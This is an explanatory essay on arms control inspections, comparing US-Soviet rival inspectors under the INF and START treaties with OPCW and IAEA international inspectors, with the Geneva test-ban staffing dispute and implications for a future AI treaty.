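# Rival inspectors or international inspectors: whom great powers admit to sensitive sites

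## Two ways to staff an arms inspection

In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit a base, depot or factory to check that a state is keeping an arms control treaty. They compare what they find with what the government has declared. Two kinds of inspectors have done most of this work. Rival inspectors are officials of one treaty party who inspect the other party's sites and report to their own government. Secretariat inspectors work for an international organisation and may not take instructions from any government.

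The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) accepted both rival and international inspectors, but on very different terms. From 1988 they let each other's officers into missile bases, and each had a team from the other side living beside one of its missile plants. Neither has given international civil servants comparable access to its nuclear forces. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons, may enter only the American facilities that Washington has put on a list. This is puzzling, since a rival's officers have an obvious motive to spy and an international official should have none. Anyone who designs a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) will face the same choice of inspectors. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue for a new international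 inspectorate.

### Inspections between Washington and Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It entered into force on 1 June 1988, and within three years the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. From 1 July 1988 each side had 60 days to send ten-person teams to the other's missile sites. The Soviet side had 130 sites, some of them in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and the American side had 31, in the United States and five countries of western Europe. The sites included working missile bases, depots, repair shops, training sites and former factories. In January 1989, for example, Soviet inspectors visited the American cruise missile wing at Greenham Common in England. Escorts from the inspected side met every team and stayed with it throughout.

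The treaty also let each side keep up to 30 resident inspectors in the other's country for up to 13 years. The Americans could live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets beside the Hercules plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that the Americans watched every truck that left the Votkinsk gate to confirm that none carried the SS-20, one of the banned missiles.

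Washington had no organisation for such work when Reagan signed the treaty. On 15 January 1988 the president ordered the Defense Department to create one, and eleven days later the deputy secretary, William H. Taft IV, set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), a history published by the US government, the agency's first charter made it responsible for running the American inspections in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and for managing everything the United States had to do when Soviet inspectors came to American sites. Early estimates were that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

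The agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, was a Soviet specialist and former army attaché to the Soviet Union. He reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, and a committee made up of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries supervised the agency and set its policy. No international body had a role in this chain. Three deputies from different parts of the government served under Lajoie. The head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency appointed the principal deputy, an INF negotiator. The Secretary of State nominated the deputy for international negotiations, and the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) chose the deputy for counterintelligence, Edward J. Curran.

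That last post fits the second half of the charter, which brought Soviet officers onto American missile sites. Washington admitted its rival's inspectors while treating them as a possible intelligence threat. Moscow had reason to do the same. Harahan records that some of the first American inspectors and escorts had been military attachés to the Soviet Union and others had served in the missile units that the treaty abolished. In 1998, the Defense Department merged the agency into the larger Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

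The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side's long-range forces to 6,000 warheads and a combined total of 1,600 intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Its inspectors again reported to their own governments. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine shared the right to inspect American sites, though Russians did most of the inspecting. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts nine types of inspection under START. The treaty's rules for counting warheads could produce totals far from the real number. The last data exchange, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, while the Pentagon put the true figure below 2,200. START expired that December.

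Its successor, New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, counted the warheads actually on the missiles. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at missile, submarine and air bases, and eight were Type Two, at places that held only non-deployed weapons.

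In a Type One inspection of a missile or submarine base, the hosts declared how many reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) sat on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted for themselves. They checked only one missile per visit, but the hosts did not know in advance which it would be. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) points out that the risk of detection could itself deter false declarations.

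### The end of the bilateral inspections

None of these inspections continues in December 2026. Those under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, when the 13-year period ran out, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Associated Press' *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, saying Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought Moscow's defeat in Ukraine. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

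Without inspections, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale breach, but thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. A state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, could not supply the warhead counts that inspectors used to make on up to ten missiles a year. The department conceded that some uncertainty about the exact number would have remained even with inspections.

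New START lapsed at midnight GMT on 5 February 2026 with no agreement to extend it, as Sobhan reported in *New START* (2026) for Deutsche Welle. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) gives the same date. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits as long as the United States did, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). That promise covers only the number of weapons and gives neither side a right to inspect the other's.

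No replacement is close. Putin, Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China has little reason to agree. It has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

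### The international inspectorates

Both international bodies, by contrast, are still at work. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to declare and destroy any they hold. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 100 inspectors. They check weapons depots, destruction plants, and commercial factories that handle chemicals usable in weapons. A member that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory. The inspectors work under a Director-General, who answers to an Executive Council of member governments and reports to it regularly. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), from March, is one of these reports.

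The OPCW's primary mission was to oversee the destruction of Cold War chemical weapons stockpiles, according to *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* (2024) by Arias, who then led the organization. Members finished destroying all declared stocks in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). Russia had finished in 2017, and the United States finished last. Some weapons, however, had not been declared. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, part of a chemical arsenal that the Assad government had hidden, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

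The IAEA, founded in 1957, is a much larger operation, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its safeguards are audits of nuclear material, inspections, and surveillance with cameras and seals, meant to reveal any diversion of material from peaceful use to weapons. It had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008) explains that the treaty does not require this of the five states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Each of the five has instead signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which it opens civil nuclear facilities of its choice to the IAEA.

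The American agreement began as a concession to industrial competitors. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspections would disrupt their nuclear industries and expose their trade secrets, while American firms would not be inspected. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to accept safeguards on all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". The resulting agreement entered into force in 1980.

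The State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* sets out how the arrangement works. Only the United States can add facilities to the list of eligible sites, and it can remove any that take on national security work. The IAEA alone chooses which listed facilities to inspect. The first list had more than 200 entries, from which the agency picked two power reactors and a fuel plant. The agency may share what its inspectors learn with staff who need it for safeguards duties and, where necessary, with its Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. It may not pass the information to any individual government. Inspectors nonetheless had some sensitive access. Between 1983 and 1985, they could enter the halls of a new centrifuge plant for enriching uranium at Portsmouth, Ohio, without notice.

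These agreements remain in use. The IAEA applied safeguards in all five nuclear-weapon states in 2024, in selected facilities only.

### Different objects under inspection

The treaties do not directly show that great powers trust a rival's officers more than international officials, because the two groups were given different things to inspect. Under INF and START, each side's inspectors checked the other's missiles, launchers and bombers, which are large, few enough to count and held by the armed forces, and both sides accepted the same limits. The IAEA tracks nuclear material through civil plants, and the OPCW deals partly with chemicals that ordinary industry uses every day. No treaty ever gave an international staff the job of counting American or Soviet missiles, so there is no case of either government turning such a staff away.

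The voluntary offer agreements also differ from the missile treaties in purpose. The American agreement sets no limit on weapons, and it lets the United States withdraw nuclear material from inspected plants for any use. It is meant to show other countries that safeguards put nobody at a commercial disadvantage, which takes only a few inspections. IAEA inspectors are also scarce at American sites because other governments wanted to limit the expense. When governments worked out the system in 1970 and 1971, they recognised that the United States and Britain would have as many eligible plants as all the states without nuclear weapons combined, and that inspecting them all fully would double the agency's safeguards budget. Australia therefore proposed, with support from Italy, Japan and West Germany, that the IAEA fully inspect only plants of advanced design or commercial sensitivity.

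The number of parties to a treaty also matters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases and on an institution's inspectors in 4.9 per cent. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share was 47.4 per cent. Two governments can manage visits to each other, but a worldwide treaty would require such arrangements between thousands of pairs of members. Either this practical difficulty or a preference for rival inspectors would therefore produce much the same pattern.

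When secretariat inspectors had weapons or weapons material to check, they sometimes gained extensive access. The OPCW's staff monitored the destruction of the American and Russian chemical arsenals. After President Bill Clinton offered in 1993 to put surplus defence material under safeguards, the IAEA began to inspect highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Both sites had supplied the American nuclear arsenal.

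## Choosing between rival inspectors and an international staff

A government that signs an inspection treaty wants inspections abroad to produce evidence it can trust and act on. When its own sites are inspected, it wants to reveal as little as possible beyond proof that it is keeping the treaty. Rival inspectors and international staff each have advantages for such a government.

### Reasons for rival inspection

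Under rival inspection, each side gets into the other's sites only by opening its own. This bargain led Washington to open a plant it might otherwise have kept closed. In the START talks, American negotiators wanted permanent monitoring at the factories that assembled Soviet mobile intercontinental missiles, but the United States had never deployed such missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, it therefore classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile and designated an assembly area at the plant that made the missile's first stage, which gave Soviet inspectors an American plant gate to monitor.

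Reciprocity can also end inspections. When the United States tried in August 2022 to resume New START visits after the pandemic, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors from flying to the United States and so made the inspections one-sided. The State Department replied that nothing prevented the Russians from coming, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Under the treaty, a commission of the two governments was supposed to handle such problems, but Russia called off the commission's November meeting four days before it was due to begin.

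Another advantage of rival inspectors is that the host knows who will receive its secrets. Under a bilateral treaty, the inspectors report to one foreign government, while an international staff comes from many countries, and a leak could reach any of them. This matters for nuclear weapons because Washington and Moscow both know how to build them, and the NPT forbids either to help other states do so. A Russian officer who glimpses an American warhead may learn something useful, but will not create a new nuclear power. But the rival is also the government most likely to use what it learns in a war with the host.

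Rival inspection also gives direct evidence to the state that must respond to a violation. If the United States found extra Russian warheads, it would have to decide whether to protest, leave the treaty or build more weapons. It could base that decision on its own officers' reports and check them against its satellite pictures. Bilateral treaties often combine inspections with this kind of monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment from them, all in bilateral treaties.

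### Reasons for an international staff

Evidence that convinces one government may not convince others. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was breaching New START. Russia rejected the finding and accused the United States of violations. Other countries had no report from independent inspectors to check the two accounts against. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This is plausible, though their data cover treaty design and not how governments received the findings.

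The other main argument for a secretariat is scale. If each of a treaty's n members can inspect every other member, there are n(n − 1) directed pairs, with France inspecting Brazil counted separately from Brazil inspecting France. Two states make 2 pairs, ten make 90, and 193, the number of United Nations members, make 37,056. A secretariat would need only 193 relationships, one with each member. If each of the 37,056 pairs produced one visit a year, the total would be about twelve times the IAEA's annual 3,000 or so verification activities.

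These figures are upper limits, because most states have nothing to inspect under a given arms treaty. If only the nine states with nuclear weapons inspected one another, there would be 72 pairs. States can also inspect as groups. After the Soviet Union broke up, five states took an active part in INF inspections. Five states could make 20 pairs, but they used only eight. The United States inspected Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, and those four divided the inspections of American sites among themselves.

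A secretariat can also spread the cost of permanent equipment over many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of national ones. The IAEA's cameras and seals, for example, keep working after its inspectors leave.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Whoever carries out an inspection may see more than the treaty requires. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a dangerous military advantage. Their mathematical model has two states, A and B, in a dispute in which B can strengthen its position by arming. A can respond with war or an arms race, or offer B better terms in exchange for a promise not to arm.

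B may break that promise in secret. In each period, its effort to arm succeeds with probability λ, and A then learns of the new weapons at once. If the effort fails, A's monitoring detects it with probability τ. A therefore discovers the cheating with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Suppose λ is 0.1. This probability is 0.37 if satellites alone detect 30 per cent of failed attempts, and rises to 0.91 if inspectors raise that detection rate to 90 per cent.

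A deal can deter secret cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the two sides' total gain from the deal compared with punishment, W is what B could expect in a conflict once armed, V is what B receives if A punishes it, k is the cost of arming, and δ is a discount for later benefits. The left side is the most that A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance of exposure. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The inequality gives a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum rises when B can arm faster or when the weapons would matter more. If satellites and spies already meet it, the parties need no inspectors.

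Inspections can also help A in a war, for instance by revealing the weak points of a base. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the deal. That level is the maximum monitoring a deal can allow, called the security requirement. When satellites and spies are not enough, a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

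Their account of the INF negotiations illustrates the trade-off. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, Washington asked for permanent access to only one production plant. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

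Both rounds concerned rival inspectors, so the choice of inspector cannot explain why the first failed and the second succeeded. The governments reached agreement because they narrowed the access and changed their view of the risk.

A third party could in principle remove the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a monitor might receive full access and report only whether the state was complying. They add that this works only if both sides trust the monitor. One side may fear that the monitor will overlook violations, while the other may fear that an enemy has placed spies on the monitor's staff.

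Iraq had grounds for the second fear in the 1990s, when a United Nations commission searched the country for banned weapons. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein's officials obstructed visits mainly at his palaces and at sites of the security service that protected him. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

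This theory gives great powers no general reason to prefer a rival's inspectors. A secretariat that kept the host's secrets would be safer for the host than officers who report to an enemy. The host would have reason to prefer the rival's inspectors if it doubted that the secretariat could keep those secrets from everyone else, or if it expected the secretariat's verdict to be biased.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs to each other. A secretariat that the two governments jointly control would receive records of chip use and request access if the evidence pointed to a breach. Daley warns that even summary records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is, and that better analysis would extract more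 from the same records. The proposal is unusual because it combines a bilateral agreement with an institutional inspector.

### The Alva Myrdal Centre's data

That combination is rare in the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, the source of the 99 compliance mechanisms that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) break the figures down further in *Who Watches?*. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95 per cent). Among the 38 multilateral mechanisms, the parties inspected each other in 53 per cent (about 20), a body created by the treaty did the work in 26 per cent (about 10), and an existing outside body did it in 21 per cent (about 8).

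Multilateral treaties relied on national inspectors slightly more often than on institutions. A treaty with many members does not necessarily have a secretariat to do its inspections, though the number of members still predicts the type of inspector much better than chance.

Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions were assigned 9 of 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. They take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when states are in conflict. But about 18 of the 21 institutional mechanisms were in multilateral treaties, so the effect may come from membership instead. A bilateral treaty can also do without a special procedure for accusations. Under New START, each side could use one of its 18 annual inspections at a base it distrusted without giving a reason. The 13 cases are provisions in agreements, so they do not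 show how often anyone used them.

Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, although both teams took part in the same research event in April 2026 and both report 99 mechanisms. The difference hardly affects the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms, but it leaves some doubt about which treaties the teams included.

A more serious problem is that several mechanisms can come from one treaty. The INF Treaty provided for first inspections of declared sites, inspections of missile destruction, final inspections of closed sites, short-notice visits and continuous monitoring at factories. The negotiators did not choose the type of inspector separately for each. The treaties average about three mechanisms each, so the 99 cases contain far fewer than 99 independent decisions. If a few American-Soviet treaties supply many of the 61 bilateral mechanisms,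 the 95 per cent figure largely describes relations between those two countries.

A treaty's text records the arrangement that negotiators finally accepted. It does not show how comfortable governments were with their inspectors, whether the negotiators would have accepted another arrangement, or how well the hosts cooperated afterwards.

### Inspections under the missile treaties

The numbers of inspections give a better idea of how governments behaved. On the first day of INF inspections, an American team went to the SS-20 missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, and 50 Soviet inspectors landed at Travis Air Force Base in California. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts the visits that each side had made by June 1994:

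| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline (first check of declared sites) | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out (final check of closed sites) | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 459 | 275 |

The totals leave out continuous monitoring at the missile plants. The United States made more visits mainly because the Soviet side had more to inspect. The treaty set equal quotas for short-notice visits, and both sides used theirs in full. It allowed each side 20 a year for three years and then 15 a year for the next five, or 105 by the end of May 1994.

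Sources give different final totals. In International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Ambassador Steven Steiner, the American representative on the treaty's commission, gave 540 American inspections and 311 by the other parties. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), published five days earlier, gave 851 American inspections and 540 by the other side. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, the fact sheet's American figure is probably the combined total. In Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001), a Russian general gave 770 American inspections and 440 Russian ones. Steiner's numbers fit the agency's earlier count best. In both his count and the general's, the Americans made about 1.7 times as many inspections as the other side.

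If Steiner and the agency counted inspections the same way, the United States made another 81 after June 1994 and the former Soviet side made another 36. The quotas for those years allowed each side 80 short-notice visits. The Americans therefore seem to have kept using nearly all their visits, while the former Soviet side used fewer than half.

START widened access. Each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year, and American inspectors had about 70 sites to cover, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Before the first round in March 1995, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency told reporters that inspectors from the former Soviet states would visit 38 American facilities. Some of these had until recently been closed even to ordinary Americans.

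New START cut the annual quota to 18 inspections, but only 35 Russian sites remained, so each side could visit about half of the other's sites in a year, compared with 40 per cent under START. Both sides used all 18 inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By February 2023 they had made 328 inspections between them, although inspections had stopped in March 2020. Nine years at the maximum of 36 a year would produce 324, so both governments must have used almost all their visits until the pandemic.

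The two governments valued this access enough to open their own bases in return. They continued the New START inspections for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

### International inspections in the United States, Russia and China

The United States, Russia and China all admit inspectors from international organisations. OPCW staff stayed at American and Russian chemical weapons destruction plants while the plants were operating, so the number of visits would understate how much they saw. In China, OPCW inspectors visit chemical factories and check the destruction of munitions that the Japanese army abandoned there during the Second World War. The IAEA inspects selected civil nuclear facilities in all three countries. The two organisations' worldwide inspection totals do not show how many inspections each country receives, and even exact national figures would partly reflect the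 size of each country's chemical and nuclear industries.

Chemical weapons come closest to a direct test of the two models. In June 1990 Washington and Moscow signed an agreement to destroy most of their chemical weapons and inspect each other's work, but it never entered into force. Both states then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroyed their stocks under OPCW inspection. Both governments thus accepted an international staff to inspect the destruction of largely the same weapons that they had first planned to inspect themselves. However, the convention also bound other countries to give up their chemical weapons, which may have mattered more to both governments than the choice of inspector.

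Unlike the United States and Russia, China was never a party to the INF Treaty, START or New START, and no treaty has allowed a rival's officers to inspect its strategic nuclear forces. Under a 1997 agreement, however, China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan inspect one another's conventional forces near their shared borders. In June 2023 the United States offered arms control talks without preconditions, which China and Russia both reportedly rejected.

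China has regularly admitted international officials to civil and chemical sites, but it has never had to choose between them and American officers to inspect a missile base. Evidence that great powers prefer rival inspectors would therefore have to come from how Washington and Moscow have behaved.

### Rival inspection in Europe and at biological sites

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe shows that rival inspection can work among many states. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in 1990, and it later had 30 parties. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each government sent its own officers, and the treaty created no international inspectorate, even though 30 parties make 870 possible pairings of an inspecting state with an inspected one.

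Quotas made this manageable. The treaty set the number of inspections each state had to accept according to how many of its military units and sites were covered, so the total burden depended on the size of its armed forces rather than on how many governments wanted to visit. NATO members also coordinated their inspections and shared the results. Like New START, the treaty's inspection system did not survive the breakdown in relations with Moscow. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

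Visits to biological sites were much harder to arrange. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 ban. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites, and later their military ones. American and British teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams made return visits. The three governments could not agree on the terms for military sites, and the visits stopped.

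Russia was admitting American officers to its nuclear missile bases in the same years, so it was willing to accept rival inspectors for some weapons but not others. One explanation is that there was more to hide at the biological sites. Another is that biological work is harder to inspect safely. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. As Daley recounts, it contrasts fixed missiles, which are easy to tell apart from civilian objects, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. To find out which it is making, an inspector may have to learn a great deal about legitimate military or commercial work.

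### Subject, membership and parity

The arrangements differ in several ways at once, but some comparisons hold the type of inspector constant:

| Arrangement | Inspectors | Subject | Parties | Obligations | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF and New START | Rival | Missiles, and bombers under New START | 2 at signature | Equal | Military bases |
| Conventional forces in Europe | Rival | Tanks, artillery and aircraft | 30 | Equal limits for the two alliances at signature | Military units and depots |
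| Biological visits of the 1990s | Rival | Laboratories and production plants | 3 | Equal | Non-military sites only |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Secretariat | Chemical weapons and industry | 193 | Equal | Weapons depots, destruction plants and factories |
| American voluntary offer | Secretariat | Civil nuclear material | The United States and the IAEA | Lighter than for states without nuclear weapons | Facilities that the IAEA picks from an American list |

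Treaty subject has a strong effect. Rival inspectors entered missile bases but not military biological sites, in the same country and the same decade.

Rival inspection can work among more parties than the number of possible pairs suggests. European governments managed it with 30 parties because they had quotas and two existing alliances. A worldwide treaty would not have those alliances, and most member states would not have enough trained officers to carry out inspections abroad. An international secretariat would be more useful for such a treaty, even if every great power preferred to use its own inspectors.

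States seem to grant more access when a treaty binds all its members equally, whoever does the inspecting. OPCW and IAEA inspectors both work for international organisations, yet the United States gave the OPCW the right to check its whole declared chemical arsenal and gave the IAEA access only to facilities on a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same ban on every member, while the NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from its safeguards. The difference in access follows from these obligations and is not evidence that Washington trusts OPCW officials more than IAEA officials.

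Inspection rules that apply equally to all countries can still put some at greater risk than others. Between the world wars, British officials resisted inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies Britain had. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", as Coe and Vaynman recount. Britain feared that even France, a country it had promised to defend, would find this out. China may have a similar concern today, since accurate information about a force of some 600 warheads would help an attacker more than the same information about one of 5,000. If so, China would have reason to refuse American inspectors, and international ones too if it thought their findings would reach Washington.

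Political timing complicates all these comparisons. Vaynman argues in a book that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make rivals willing to try agreements with intensive verification. The INF Treaty came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and START came in the last months of the Soviet Union. Some of the access that American and Soviet inspectors gained may therefore have come from the upheaval in Moscow rather than from their being a rival's officials.

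## Choosing who directs an international inspectorate

Governments that agree on an international inspectorate still have to decide who will run it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued over this between 1958 and 1963 while trying to negotiate a nuclear test ban. Each side changed its proposals for the staff while the subject, membership and obligations under discussion stayed largely the same, so the bargaining shows what each government wanted from inspectors more directly than a comparison of finished treaties would.

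### The proposed control organisation

The three governments opened their conference in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That summer, scientists from both blocs had recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts, with seismometers and other instruments to detect explosions. The instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would also have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors.

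The West wanted a single Administrator to run this network, as Jacobson and Stein recount in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966). The Administrator would answer to a small commission with permanent seats for the three nuclear powers, and all the treaty's members would meet once a year. Each post would have 32 technicians, none from the host country, and 29 communications and support staff. The posts alone would employ about 10,000 people, at a time when the United Nations Secretariat had little more than 4,000. If a tremor met fixed criteria, an inspection team would go to the site whether or not the host agreed.

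The Soviet plan had no Administrator. Citizens of the host country would run each post, and one or two "control officers" from the other side would seal the instruments, watch the staff collect the data and countersign the reports. Host nationals would also make up most of any inspection team. The commission could make important decisions only if all three nuclear powers agreed. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, repeatedly said that each side would "control" the other, using the word in its French sense of checking.

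Moscow thus began with a weak form of rival inspection, and the West with a secretariat. Western officials wanted evidence that nobody could dispute, because they doubted they could denounce the treaty and resume testing based on secret intelligence alone. Soviet officials expected Western governments to outvote them in any international body. When the United Nations enlarged its Disarmament Commission to 25 members in 1957, 16 of them American allies, the Soviet Union boycotted it (Nogee, 1960, *The diplomacy of disarmament*).

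### The nationality of the staff

The argument over the control posts began with the loyalty of their staff. Western delegates said that a technician who detected a test by his own country would be torn between his government and the organisation, and might not report it. Tsarapkin replied that an international staff would in practice be mostly Western, like the secretariats of other international bodies.

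The two sides gradually moved closer. By March 1959 Moscow was willing to accept four or five foreign officers at each post, and in May the West agreed to some host nationals. In July the West proposed that Soviet citizens fill a third of the places, Britons and Americans another third, and people from other countries the rest. Moscow accepted this in December, provided that Western allies, Soviet allies and neutral states supplied equal parts of the last third.

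On a technical staff of 30, the formula meant ten Soviet citizens, ten from Britain and the United States combined, and ten others. Without the Soviet condition, an Administrator could have filled the last ten places from Western countries, giving the West 20 of the 30. The West refused to write a fixed split into the treaty, arguing that alliances change and that the Administrator needed some discretion. In June 1960 Britain offered to keep "an equal balance" between the two sides' interests, but Moscow did not accept. The Soviet Union also insisted that a host national head each post, while the West wanted to bar host nationals from the job.

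In May 1960 the West suggested that Western nationals serve on the on-site teams inspecting the Soviet Union, and that Soviet nationals serve on those inspecting the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union wanted every team on a nuclear power's territory to be half Soviet and half British or American, so that the host's own citizens would always take part. In August 1961 the United States proposed that neutral countries supply half of each team and that the host's rival supply the other half and the leader.

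### A single administrator or three directors

By 1960 Moscow had accepted a single Administrator, provided all three nuclear powers agreed on the appointment. The negotiators expected to choose someone from a neutral country. Moscow also wanted deputies from each side in the Administrator's office. The West at first objected to national representatives inside an international staff, but in July 1960 all three governments accepted five deputies, one from a neutral country and two from each side. They could not agree on who would appoint the deputies.

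On 21 March 1961 Tsarapkin abandoned the single Administrator and demanded a council of three, with one member each from the Soviet bloc, the West and the neutral states. The three would have to "act in agreement", and he would not say what would happen if they disagreed. "We are never again going to be caught with a neutral," he said, according to TIME. Khrushchev was angry with Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, from neutral Sweden, over the United Nations operation in the Congo, and had already demanded a similar arrangement, known as the troika, for the United Nations.

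On 10 April, Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann why he objected. *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes his principle that "while there are neutral countries there are no neutral men". A Swedish or Indian Administrator would still have opinions and have to make decisions that helped one side or the other. Lippmann concluded that Khrushchev would cooperate only if the Soviet Union had a veto over administration as well as policy.

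Western negotiators replied that giving each of the three directors a veto could stop the organisation from doing anything effective. A director whose government had carried out a secret test could block the inspection that would expose it. The negotiators also feared that a concession in Geneva would strengthen Khrushchev's case for three heads at the United Nations.

Moscow may have made the demand partly to stall. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes an April 1961 memorandum by John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, who thought Soviet negotiators intended to avoid a prompt agreement. Jacobson and Stein point out that preparations for that autumn's large Soviet test series must have been well under way by March. But Moscow had resisted a strong executive since 1958, well before the Congo crisis, so it probably did distrust a single director, even if it timed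 the demand tactically.

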